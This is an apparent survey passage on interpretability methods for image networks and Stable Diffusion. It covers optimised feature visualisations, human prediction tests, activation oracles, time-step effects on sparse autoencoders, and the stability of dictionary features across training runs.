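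Even a heatmap that highlights the right area may not identify what makes a feature fire, because one area has many properties. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found features in the recognition networks DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 that were active in nearly the same places but represented different things, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. They changed one feature in the network's activations and used a separately trained decoder to turn the result back into an image. The dataset examples for one feature were consistent with pale tail feathers, a tail pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which showed that the feature represented pale tail feathers.

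They tested such images on 1000 features per setting. GPT-5.6 Terra received an explanation of a feature and had to choose which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for bird photographs with DINOv3:

| Evidence in the explanation | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 |
| Strongest examples | 66.3 |
| Strongest examples and altered images | 68.2 |
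| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 |

Adding the altered images to the strongest and weakest examples helped in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding the weakest examples to the strongest had a larger effect in every setting and required much less computation.

Gu and colleagues also fed the altered images back into the network to check whether the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction. For features of individual patches, it moved as intended only 64.4 per cent of the time.

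The same check would help with feature 9984 and needs no new experiment, because each LVO run starts from the steered picture. The activation at the first optimisation step therefore measures how strongly that picture activates the feature. A low value would mean steering did not produce what the feature responds to. A value near the normal maximum, in a picture without diagonals, would cast doubt on the diagonal interpretation.

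### Asking about activations in words

Describing activations in words can help when a property is hard to recognise in any picture. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model, which they call a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network condenses the activations of a whole layer into 64 vectors, which the language model receives along with a question. The training data came from 500,000 generated pictures with five questions each. Some questions were about things in the prompt, and others were about details the generator had filled in, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt didn't specify it.

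On new pictures, the oracle answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that saw the partly denoised image decoded at the same step, at all three steps tested (6, 13 and 21 of 28). The oracle did poorly without activations or with those of another picture, so it wasn't just guessing from the question. After step 6, its accuracy improved little on object placement but considerably on colours and textures. This fits the idea that a composition feature active late in generation might be detecting a layout that already exists.

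The oracle's correct answers show that the activations contain information about the final picture, but not that the generator uses it. To test for effects on the picture, Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the generator until the oracle gave a desired answer, such as "Pencil" for the medium. With the smallest permitted change to the images, 40.6 per cent of the results had the target attribute, compared with 16.8 per cent for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. They also used the oracle's gradients to rank 1375 components of the generator. Swapping the outputs of the top four between two generations transferred the attribute that differed between them in 56.2 per cent of cases, compared with 7.5 per cent for four random components.

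The oracle complements feature visualisation but doesn't replace it, because it describes everything in a layer at once and doesn't isolate what activates one feature. Yamamoto and colleagues tested it on only one generator and used another language model to judge the results. Wrong answers are hard to interpret, since the information may be missing from the activations or the oracle may have failed to read it.

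## Whether people learn anything from the images

Yamamoto and colleagues could score their oracle because its questions had right answers. Researchers can similarly score a person who looks at an optimised image. The person studies the image, then predicts which of two new images activates the unit more strongly, and the researchers check the prediction against the unit's measured activations. By this standard, a visualisation is informative if it improves people's predictions of how the unit responds to images they haven't seen.

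Recognising what an optimised image shows and agreeing on a label for it are easier than predicting which images will activate the unit. Suppose a unit responds to wet pavement, but its optimised image clearly shows an umbrella. Everyone recognises the umbrella and labels the image "umbrella". When asked whether a photo of a beach umbrella or one of a wet street without umbrellas will activate the unit more, everyone then wrongly picks the beach umbrella.

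Görgün and colleagues' user study of VITAL, the method that matches real activations, measured recognition and labelling. In the first two tasks, people rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched a class name, and how well a picture for an internal neuron matched photographs that strongly activate it. In the third, people described a picture in a few words, and a program compared the description with the true label. The second task comes closest to prediction, but VITAL builds its pictures for internal neurons from strongly activating patches, so some resemblance is almost guaranteed. The task also included no weakly activating photographs, so it couldn't measure whether the picture helps people distinguish them from strongly activating ones.

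### Prediction tests from 2020 to 2023

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first prediction test for units inside a recognition network. They used GoogLeNet and the optimisation method of Olah and colleagues. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and participants picked the one they thought activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

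Ten people familiar with such networks did this for 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised references and close to chance with no references. With dataset examples, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave the same ordering. The 10 experts did no better than the 13 laypeople. In the first experiment, nine channels chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than the randomly chosen ones. With so few channels and participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, so it is only weak evidence that the examples selected for papers are no easier than typical ones.

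One objection is that the new images were also photographs, which favours photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but optimised images might still be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

The next experiment tested the more specific claim that optimised images show which part of an image causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a greyish square of average colour covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who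 knows that the channel detects eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

Fifty crowdworkers in each of five groups passed the attention checks. Those shown optimised images were right 67 per cent of the time, and those shown no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. Workers shown dataset examples, a mixture of dataset examples and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. Always choosing the copy whose main object was least covered gave 63 per cent and required no knowledge of the channel. The two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

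| Test on GoogLeNet | Optimised images (%) | Dataset examples (%) | No references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 82 | 92 | Near 50 |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 72 | 91 | Not tested |
| Two photographs, one reference image | 64 | 73 | Not tested |
| Two covered copies of a photograph | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the two-photograph test to nine recognition networks. They drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. Dataset examples helped people more than optimised images did in all seven networks tested with both. The researchers left out optimised images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no method they trusted for those networks. Optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained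 to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but its dataset examples were still far more helpful.

They then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones near the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Accuracy with dataset examples dropped sharply, and accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. This is the most damaging of these results for optimised images, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do. People had apparently learned something about the peak of the unit's response but very little about the rest.

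Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were right more often than less confident ones for almost every network when participants saw dataset examples, but for two networks at most when they saw optimised images. People shown optimised images therefore often couldn't tell whether they had understood the unit.

### Testing the defence of optimised images

The main argument for optimised images is that they can separate things that occur together in photographs, such as a bird and its branch. If people benefited from this, it should have helped them in the test with covered photographs, where they had to know which part mattered. But optimised images gave them no measurable advantage over dataset examples. However, the squares were 90 pixels wide and would cover about a sixth of a standard 224 × 224 input. A square that size can hide a bird's head and much of its plumage,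 so the test could have missed an advantage in separating features that lie close together. The test also included only one layer position in each of two branches at nine depths of a single network. The result counts against a large benefit, but doesn't rule out a benefit for particular units.

A second defence is that these experiments used a method from 2017, and newer methods produce clearer pictures. Fel and colleagues tested one newer method, MACO, on the covered-photograph task with 19 classes, such as broccoli and llama, and showed one group no visualisations. Compared with that group, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with masked MACO images and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. For example, if people without images were right 60 per cent of the time, people with masked images would be right about 75 per cent of the time, and people with unmasked images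 about 79 per cent. The older method was not significantly better than no images.

Such a test can easily go wrong. In the pilot study by Fel and colleagues, the less harmful square often fell on the background, and people without any visualisation were right 83 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

People evidently learned something from MACO's images, but the units were class outputs, so anyone who recognised broccoli in the picture had effectively learned the unit's name. The experiment also had no group that saw dataset examples. Clearer pictures can improve predictions, but showing that optimised images are useful would require comparing a newer method with dataset examples on units inside a network, which none of these experiments does.

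### Newer tasks

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph test. They repeated it for two networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range. These photographs carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32. People could still use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer.

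The flaw can change how models rank. ResNet-50 originally scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent, but measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, gaining more than 26 points to ResNet-50's 23. The same shortcut may have inflated some of Borowski and colleagues' scores, perhaps more for dataset examples, since weakly activating photographs resemble the wrong answer more than optimised images do. It can't explain the whole gap between dataset examples and optimised images, because dataset examples also did better when people saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

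Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. In one, people click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in words. A program scores each click by ranking the feature's heatmap value at that point against all the other pixels, on a scale where a pixel with the average value scores 50. If the average value lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from there to the top and scores 75, while a click at the 35th percentile scores 25. Clicking at random would average 40 in this example, so 50 is not exactly the chance score.

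One study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about dictionary features of six vision transformers. The median click score was 86 for an ordinary classifier, ViT-B, and between 71 and about 80 for four newer general-purpose models. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of these four, although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. Features active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to interpret.

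This human experiment is the closest to the Stable Diffusion work in one respect, because it concerns sparse autoencoder features. But every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the scores don't show what the optimised image contributed. The click task could easily be run with and without that image.

### Replacing the human rater

Testing a whole network with human participants is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated measures and check them against people's answers.

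*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed a numerical index of interpretability and had a computer take the two-photograph test instead of people. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a measure that replaces people's choices with a model of how similar two images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the measure's scores correlate with human results, and the differences it finds between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

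Similarity is a doubtful substitute for human judgement when a unit's examples share an abstract property. The dataset examples for feature 9984 in Stable Diffusion share no object or texture, so a similarity measure might rate the feature as uninterpretable even if it responds consistently to diagonals. The measure could also underrate what a person would learn from an optimised image, because such an image looks unlike any photograph.

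Researchers can use a vision-language model to look for more abstract properties. For example, the test that Gu and colleagues ran with GPT-5.6 Terra would also work with optimised images instead of altered ones.

Such a model would still need checking against people. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people and a program identified emotions in partly hidden faces. The explanation method determined which pixels were visible, and the choice of method clearly affected people's accuracy but had much less effect on the program's. With more than 45 per cent of the pixels visible, people made no mistakes, while the program was right only about 60 per cent of the time. An automated rater can therefore miss differences between explanations that matter to people.

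### The missing test for Stable Diffusion

Szokalski and Modrzejewski left a quantitative study for future work because the field has no accepted metric. They are partly right. Görgün and colleagues also write that the field lacks thorough benchmarks and clear metrics, and the flaw in the two-photograph test shows that even an established task can give misleading results.

The lack of an accepted metric justifies caution about any single score, but it doesn't justify having no scores, because a test can be useful without being universally accepted. Szokalski and Modrzejewski asked whether dictionary features give more interpretable pictures than raw channels, and whether optimisation reveals things that dataset examples miss. Both questions are comparisons, so a shared task with suitable controls can answer them without an absolute scale of interpretability. The works they cite as precedents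 for judging by eye date from 2015 to 2017, before the first prediction test of this kind. By May 2026 researchers had been using such tests for more than five years, and the code was public.

### One trial for feature 9984

Feature 9984 is a good candidate for a trial, because the claim that its optimised images reveal more than its dataset examples can be tested. The trial could use t = 301, where the feature's optimised activation was highest.

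The researcher first generates 50 pictures from one prompt, such as cats in a pointillist style, with 50 different seeds. None of the reference images may come from this prompt. The program encodes each picture as a latent and adds the amount of noise for t = 301. It then runs the U-Net with the same prompt and averages the feature's activation over all positions. It repeats this with the same ten noise draws for every picture and averages the results, so that the order of the pictures doesn't depend on one unusual draw.

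The pictures with the highest and lowest average activations, say 1.4 and 0.1, become the two choices. Both show cats in the same style, so a participant can't choose correctly just by matching the object or style to the references. If the feature responds to diagonals, the cats should be arranged differently in the two pictures.

The participant sees five optimised images of feature 9984 on the left, one for each starting seed, and the two cat pictures on the right in random order. The instructions say that a computer program "prefers" images like those on the left, and ask which cat picture it would prefer. The participant chooses one and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The correct answer is the picture with an activation of 1.4. There are no weakly activating references, which removes the shortcut that Colin and colleagues found.

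Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, but a more useful baseline is the accuracy of people who see no references, since they may choose the more colourful or striking picture and happen to be right. If 30 people answer this trial, pure guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers only about 5 per cent of the time. But if 60 per cent of people choose correctly without references, 18 correct answers are expected, and 20 would be little evidence that the references helped. A single pair of pictures can also be unrepresentative, so testing the feature requires several pairs from different prompts.

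Five groups of participants would separate the main explanations:

| Reference images | What a high score would indicate |
|---|---|
| None | The choice is easy without knowing the feature |
| Optimised images of another feature | Any optimised images help, whatever the feature |
| Steered starting images | The information was there before optimisation |
| Dataset examples | People can find the pattern in ordinary pictures |
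| Optimised images of feature 9984 | The optimised images are informative, if the first three groups score lower |

If Szokalski and Modrzejewski are right, the last group should do better than the group with dataset examples. That would reverse the GoogLeNet result and be good evidence that optimisation has a use in image generators that it lacked in GoogLeNet. If the last two groups scored about the same, the optimised images might still be informative, but they would add little to a method that is already common and takes less computation. A stricter version would use a picture and its mirror image as the two choices, provided their activations differ enough.

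The experiment would be affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues paid each participant 2.79 dollars for a session with 40 main trials, and 63 people were enough for 30 answers on each of 84 units. Five such groups would cost about 880 dollars before platform fees. If the units were 42 dictionary features and 42 raw channels, the experiment would also test whether the dictionary makes the images more informative. It should include some pairs with less extreme activations, because people's understanding of optimised images broke down on those in recognition networks.

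## Stability across seeds, time-steps, settings and dictionaries

If an optimised image is evidence about a unit, another researcher who repeats the procedure should get an image with much the same content. However, changing the seed, time-step, settings or dictionary can affect the result.

| What changes | What a different picture could mean |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The search ends at different local maxima, or the content comes from the starting image |
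| Time-step | The unit responds to different things early and late, or the search fails at some noise levels |
| Regulariser setting | Some of the content comes from the regulariser |
| Training run of the dictionary | The feature itself is partly an accident of training |

The last row applies only to dictionary features. A raw channel stays the same however many dictionaries a researcher trains on the layer.

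Pictures of one feature should resemble each other more than they resemble pictures of other features. Agreement between pictures of the same feature isn't enough, because a procedure that drew diagonals for every unit would be perfectly stable. If a similarity score averages 0.80 for two pictures of the same feature and 0.75 for pictures of two different features, most of the similarity comes from the procedure, and only 0.05 is specific to the feature.

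### When different pictures are both right

A feature with several facets should give several pictures. Suppose an image contains an amount p of rose and an amount q of tulip, each between 0 and 1, and a flower feature has the activation

a = max(5p, 4q)

Starting from p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the rose term is 1.0 and the tulip term is 1.2. Only the larger term affects the activation, so the ascent adds tulip until a = 4. Starting from p = 0.3 and q = 0.3, the rose term is larger, and the ascent ends with a rose at a = 5. Both pictures are correct, but a researcher who used one seed would see only one of them.

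Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that their dictionary features may have several facets. When they optimised feature 10 with noise, one range penalty strength gave colourful abstract patterns, and a higher strength gave a reddish-brown mass in the centre of the image. They suggest that the penalty can push the search towards different interpretations of the same feature.

Two measurements would help to distinguish facets from failed searches. A picture of a facet should activate the feature strongly when the penalties are left out of the score, which a picture from a stalled run would not do. It should also correspond to its own group of dataset examples, which adversarial noise would not.

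### The same seed for different units

Szokalski and Modrzejewski used the same five seeds for every feature, so units can be compared as well as seeds. By comparing units, they recognised that the house-like shape from steering channel 5 came from the seed. Someone who had looked only at channel 5 might have called it a house detector. The same comparison would work for optimised images, and it could show whether diagonals appear for many features.

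Comparing images of the same unit across seeds distinguished the case studies fairly well. Channel 1214 gave different noise for different seeds at two of its peaks, while feature 9984 kept its diagonal strokes in the published pictures. Those pictures are a selection, so a count of how many of the feature's 30 runs showed the diagonal would be more informative.

The five seeds are also less independent than five random starts, because all five starting images come from steering the model in the same direction, and the three peaks share them. The results are therefore more likely to agree than if they had started from unrelated images.

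### Noise and transformations

The sweeps show one picture for each feature and setting, so a difference between two settings could be ordinary variation between runs unless it recurs.

Adding schedule-matched noise improved raw channels 19 and 30, made channels 21 and 25 worse, and made no clear difference to the other two. For dictionary features, the best setting for the random transformations sometimes depended on whether noise was added. In the table, "mild" means shifts of 1 position and rotations of 5 degrees, "medium" means 8 positions and 15 degrees, and "strong" means 16 positions and 45 degrees, with larger changes of scale at each level.

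| Dictionary feature | Time-step in the noise test | Effect of noise | Best transformations without noise | Best transformations with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 641 | Little | No difference | No difference |
| 14 | 1 | Little | Mild | Strong |
| 15 | 161 | Slightly better | None | Mild |
| 21 | 1 | Little | Medium | Medium |
| 23 | 41 | Little | No difference | No difference |
| 27 | 561 | Worse | None | Strong |

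Noise had little effect on four of the six features. Three of these were tested at t = 1 or t = 41, where the noise has a weight of only about 0.04 or 0.2, so their results are weak evidence of stability. The fourth, feature 10, was stable under a large amount of noise.

### Feature 14: a crowd or cables

Feature 14 is the clearest case of a setting that changes the subject of a picture, as its crowd-like texture turned into cables. Strong transformations and a moment penalty of 0.5 each produced cables both with and without noise. A range penalty of 0.5 produced them only without noise, and blurring the gradient smeared them quickly. Since the cables appeared under several regularisers, they are unlikely to be an artefact of any single one.

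The result with the range penalty suggests that a small change can switch the outcome from one to the other. If that sweep also used t = 1, noise with a weight of 0.04 was enough to determine whether the visualisation showed a crowd or cables.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the change from the crowd to the cables as both an escape from an uninterpretable local maximum and the discovery of a more meaningful facet, which are different claims. If the crowd is a poor local maximum, the cables should activate the feature more strongly when both pictures are scored without penalties or transformations. If both are facets, the crowd texture should also appear in dataset examples. One published example may show it, since its prompt asked for a butterfly in a pointillist style, which builds a picture out of small dots. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report neither the two activations nor a search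 for dataset examples with the crowd texture.

### Choosing the better-looking picture

Szokalski and Modrzejewski reported the better of the two noise settings for each feature, which favours clear pictures. Suppose 5 per cent of the pictures of a meaningless unit look clear by chance. The better of two independent pictures would look clear about 10 per cent of the time, and the best of 30 about 79 per cent. Pictures of the same unit aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

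Someone who chooses a picture for its quality while able to see the feature's dataset examples and steered images, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski did, may prefer the picture that matches them. The match is then weaker evidence that the picture represents the feature correctly.

The problem is limited for features 9984 and 10331, because only the noise switch could be set separately for each feature. The other settings came from tuning on other features. A fixed rule, such as using noise at every time-step above 100, would remove this choice. Alternatively, a researcher could choose the setting using two seeds and judge the feature only on the other three.

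### How activations shift during denoising

As the proportion of noise in the input falls during denoising, the typical size and spread of a layer's activations change, so the same value can be typical at one time-step and unusual at another. Suppose a channel averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2 early in generation, and averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 late. An early value of 5 and a late value of 1.25 are both half a standard deviation above the mean, but an autoencoder that isn't given the time-step treats the first as four times as large.

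Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, correct for this before the activations enter the autoencoder:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network learns the two functions of t. In the example, the scale is −0.5 early and 1 late, and the shift is −2 at both times, so an early value of 5 and a late value of 1.25 both become 0.5.

*TIDE* tested the method on PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. On new images, the correction reduced the mean squared reconstruction error from 0.0126 to 0.0102. *TIDE* also put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured the quality of its pictures with FID, where lower is better. The original model scored 7.30, compared with 7.93 using a plain autoencoder and 7.45 using *TIDE*'s method. In the second-to-last block, however, the plain autoencoder did better, with 7.34 compared with 7.64. Better reconstruction doesn't show that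 a feature keeps the same meaning at every time-step.

The dictionary for up1.1 has no such correction. Feature 9984 therefore has the same encoder weights throughout, but a general shift in the activations could move it into or out of the 32 features that stay active. Such a shift might contribute to failures at a single peak, such as the plain image for feature 10331.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, avoided the problem by training separate autoencoders for different time-steps. They could control a picture's composition early in generation and its style in the middle, but only minor details of texture at the end. A feature's role may therefore really change over time, so different pictures at different peaks need not be a failure. With separate dictionaries, however, a feature in one has no given counterpart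 in the next.

### Following one feature through time

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on whole sequences of activations, recorded from a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six time-steps between 981 and 1. Much of each activation carries over from the one before, so a linear rule predicted 67 per cent of the variance at the later five time-steps. An autoencoder trained on the raw sequences would use much of its capacity to represent this repeated content.

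The autoencoder instead receives the first activation and then only the part of each later activation that the linear rule fails to predict. If the rule predicts 1.8 and the actual value is 2.5, the input is the residual, 0.7. Each feature then has a direction for every time-step, so a researcher can follow it through generation and see when it appears.

To test this, the researchers changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A classifier then predicted the step from the change in feature activations. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

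| Dictionary | Correct step (%) | Variance of raw activations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One for whole sequences, with residuals | 45 | 47 |
| One for whole sequences, without residuals | 31 | 58 |
| Separate for each time-step, with residuals | 63 | 44 |
| Shared by all time-steps | 35 | 53 |

Separate dictionaries did best because which feature is active already reveals the time-step. The dictionary for up1.1 is shared, so it keeps one set of features throughout but gives little information about when a change occurred. Yeung and colleagues trained only one model of each type, so their results don't show whether another training run would find the same features.

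The carry-over also makes agreement between time-steps weaker evidence. A picture that activates a feature at one time-step will often activate it at the next, so similar dataset examples at neighbouring peaks are not independent evidence. Agreement between optimised images is somewhat stronger evidence, because each run optimises the latent separately.

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended one dictionary to four attention blocks and all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion XL. Small adapters correct for differences between blocks, and further terms for the time-step. They then selected the ten features that best distinguished prompts with a concept from prompts without it, and repeated the selection under changed conditions. They compared the selections by Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of ten that share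 seven features have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

Averaged over eight objects, the overlap was 0.811 with different prompts, 0.735 with a different range of time-steps, and 0.525 with different seeds. Changing the seed therefore replaced about three of the ten features. Dictionaries for a model that generates in one step were more stable across seeds, with an overlap of 0.737. Lei and Yao think random differences build up over 50 steps, so they average over several seeds. Removing the correction for the time-step lowered the overlap between time ranges only from 0.735 to 0.720, so the correction contributed little to stability.

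The features that represent a concept also change during generation. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between the current top five features and the initial ones fell from 0.746 to 0.485. A visualisation of one "horse" feature at one time-step may therefore show only part of how the model represents horses.

### Matching two dictionaries

Every picture of a dictionary feature also depends on the training run that produced the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same feature directions and activations, ignoring differences in the order or sign of the features.

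Since feature 9984 in one run has no reason to be feature 9984 in another, a program first has to pair the features. It computes the cosine similarity of every possible pair, which is the dot product when all directions have length 1. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing π with the highest average:

S = max (1/n) Σ dᵢ · d′π(i)

Suppose the first dictionary has features A, B and C, the second has P, Q and R, and these are the similarities:

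| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Pairing A with P, the most similar pair, leaves B with Q and C with R, and gives an average of (0.97 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.62. The best pairing is A with Q, B with P and C with R, which gives (0.91 + 0.94 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.75. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. The average doesn't show that A and B have close counterparts and C doesn't, so anyone who visualises C needs C's own score of 0.40.

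In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 2000 features on the recognition network DINOv2, changing only the random seed between four runs. Ordinary top-k autoencoders had a stability of 0.542. In one case, no feature in another run had a similarity above 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees) to the second most important feature for "rabbit".

To fix this, they build each decoder direction from real activations. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters, make each direction a weighted average of the cluster centres, and allow a small correction. For example, with centres (2, 0) and (0, 2) and weights 0.75 and 0.25, the direction is (1.5, 0.5) before the correction. Stability rose to 0.927, while the share of variance explained fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent.

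Some of this gain may not reflect better features. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre in a fixed order, so runs that share centres also share a starting dictionary. The new directions are also more similar to each other. The strongest shared direction accounts for about 17 per cent of their total squared length, compared with less than 1 per cent before. This raises the similarity even of unrelated features, though not by enough to explain a score of 0.927. Starting each run from a different dictionary would be a stricter test.

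### The same dictionary with different active features

Stable directions don't guarantee stable activations. For example, suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and two features may be active. The activation vector (3, 1) is 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. It is also 2.83 times the third plus 1.41 times the fourth, apart from rounding. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct the vector perfectly with no active features in common.

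Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity. They also prove that the directions and activations are nearly determined when the reconstruction error is low, features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and the data contain varied combinations of features. Their identifiable autoencoders therefore allow negative activations and penalise overlap between features that are active together. One version also uses a multi-step encoder.

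The autoencoders compared were trained independently, each with 4096 features, 40 of them active. The second measure below is the number of active features that two runs share, divided by the number active in at least one of them.

| Data and autoencoder | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, top-k | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial data, identifiable, several steps | 0.999 | 0.997 |
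| DINOv2, top-k | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2, identifiable | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2, identifiable, several steps | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The version that almost solved the artificial problem was the least stable on DINOv2, although it had the lowest reconstruction error there. Two runs of the ordinary top-k autoencoder had an overlap of 0.519, which means they agreed on about 27 of the 40 active features. The stability of its directions was 0.836, much higher than the 0.542 in the experiment by Fel and colleagues on the same network. The two groups used different dictionary sizes and training procedures, and Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on the training procedure. We therefore can't assume that either figure applies to Stable Diffusion.

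The activations matter because LVO maximises the encoder's score, while the matching compares decoder directions. Two matched features could write the same direction into the layer but respond to different images. Nobody appears to have retrained the dictionary for up1.1 and visualised the matched features. Training three new dictionaries would take about 84 hours on one GPU at the speed of the original. If the closest counterparts of feature 9984 also produced diagonals, the feature would be unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

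### What the best possible image can guarantee

Suppose every run, under every setting, found the single image that activates a unit most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what this image would guarantee about the unit's response to other images. In their analysis, a person is given the images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activation values, and has to predict the activation for a new image.

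Two linear units are enough to show the difficulty. Their inputs are two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂  
g(x) = x₁ + 3x₂

Units f and g both respond most to the white image (1, 1), with an activation of 4, and least to the black image (0, 0), with an activation of 0. Their visualisations are identical and would be perfectly stable across seeds. But for the image (1, 0), f is 3 and g is 1, so the visualisations don't show whether a unit's activation on that image is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

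Always guessing the midpoint, here 2, keeps the error within half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. This also holds for much simpler functions, including those whose output never falls when a pixel gets brighter. A better guarantee requires strong knowledge about the unit. For example, if its activation can change only slowly as the image changes, a person can at least tell which extreme the activation is closer to.

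These are limits on guarantees, and typical units may be much easier to predict than the worst case. People who saw optimised images of GoogLeNet's channels predicted activations better than chance. The limits also depend on which images the search allows. If it allowed only images of a fixed length, the best images for the two linear units would be proportional to (3, 1) and (1, 3), and a person could tell the units apart.

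Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a practical problem in GoogLeNet by optimising images for the class outputs and comparing their activations in earlier layers with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An optimised "cat" therefore activated the cat output largely through a different path in the network than a photograph of a cat did. The test used the optimisation method of 2017, and newer methods might do better. A similar test in Stable Diffusion could compare optimised latents with dataset examples in the layers before up1.1, with the same amount of noise added to both.

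Someone with access to a network can also alter it to produce misleading visualisations while its behaviour on ordinary images barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining it with other methods such as dataset examples.

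## Realism and faithfulness to the feature

A picture can look realistic and come out the same on every run but still misrepresent a feature. Image quality, closeness to natural images and faithfulness to the feature are separate properties, and a method can improve one while worsening another.

Image quality means sharpness, good contrast and few artefacts. It is separate from realism, which a blurred snapshot has and a clean cartoon lacks. Faithfulness is how well the picture reflects what activates the feature in the network's normal operation, and neither quality nor realism guarantees it.

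Suppose a feature responds to wire mesh. A generator might produce a realistic picture of a parrot behind the mesh of its cage. The mesh activates the feature, but most viewers would conclude that the feature detects parrots. Gradient ascent on pixels might instead produce smeared grey lines that cross at odd angles. That picture doesn't look like a photograph, but a viewer who concluded that the feature detects crossing lines would predict its responses fairly well.

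### Why the best image can be untypical

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), Zhou and colleagues describe these trade-offs in terms of probability. Let s(x) be the feature's activation for image x, and p(x) the probability density of x among natural images. Ordinary feature visualisation maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R is the regulariser. The same image also maximises

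π(x) ∝ exp( s(x) − λR(x) )

because the exponential function always rises with its input. The optimised image is therefore the mode of the distribution π, the point where its density is highest. The regulariser acts as a rough substitute for p(x), with density proportional to exp(−λR(x)).

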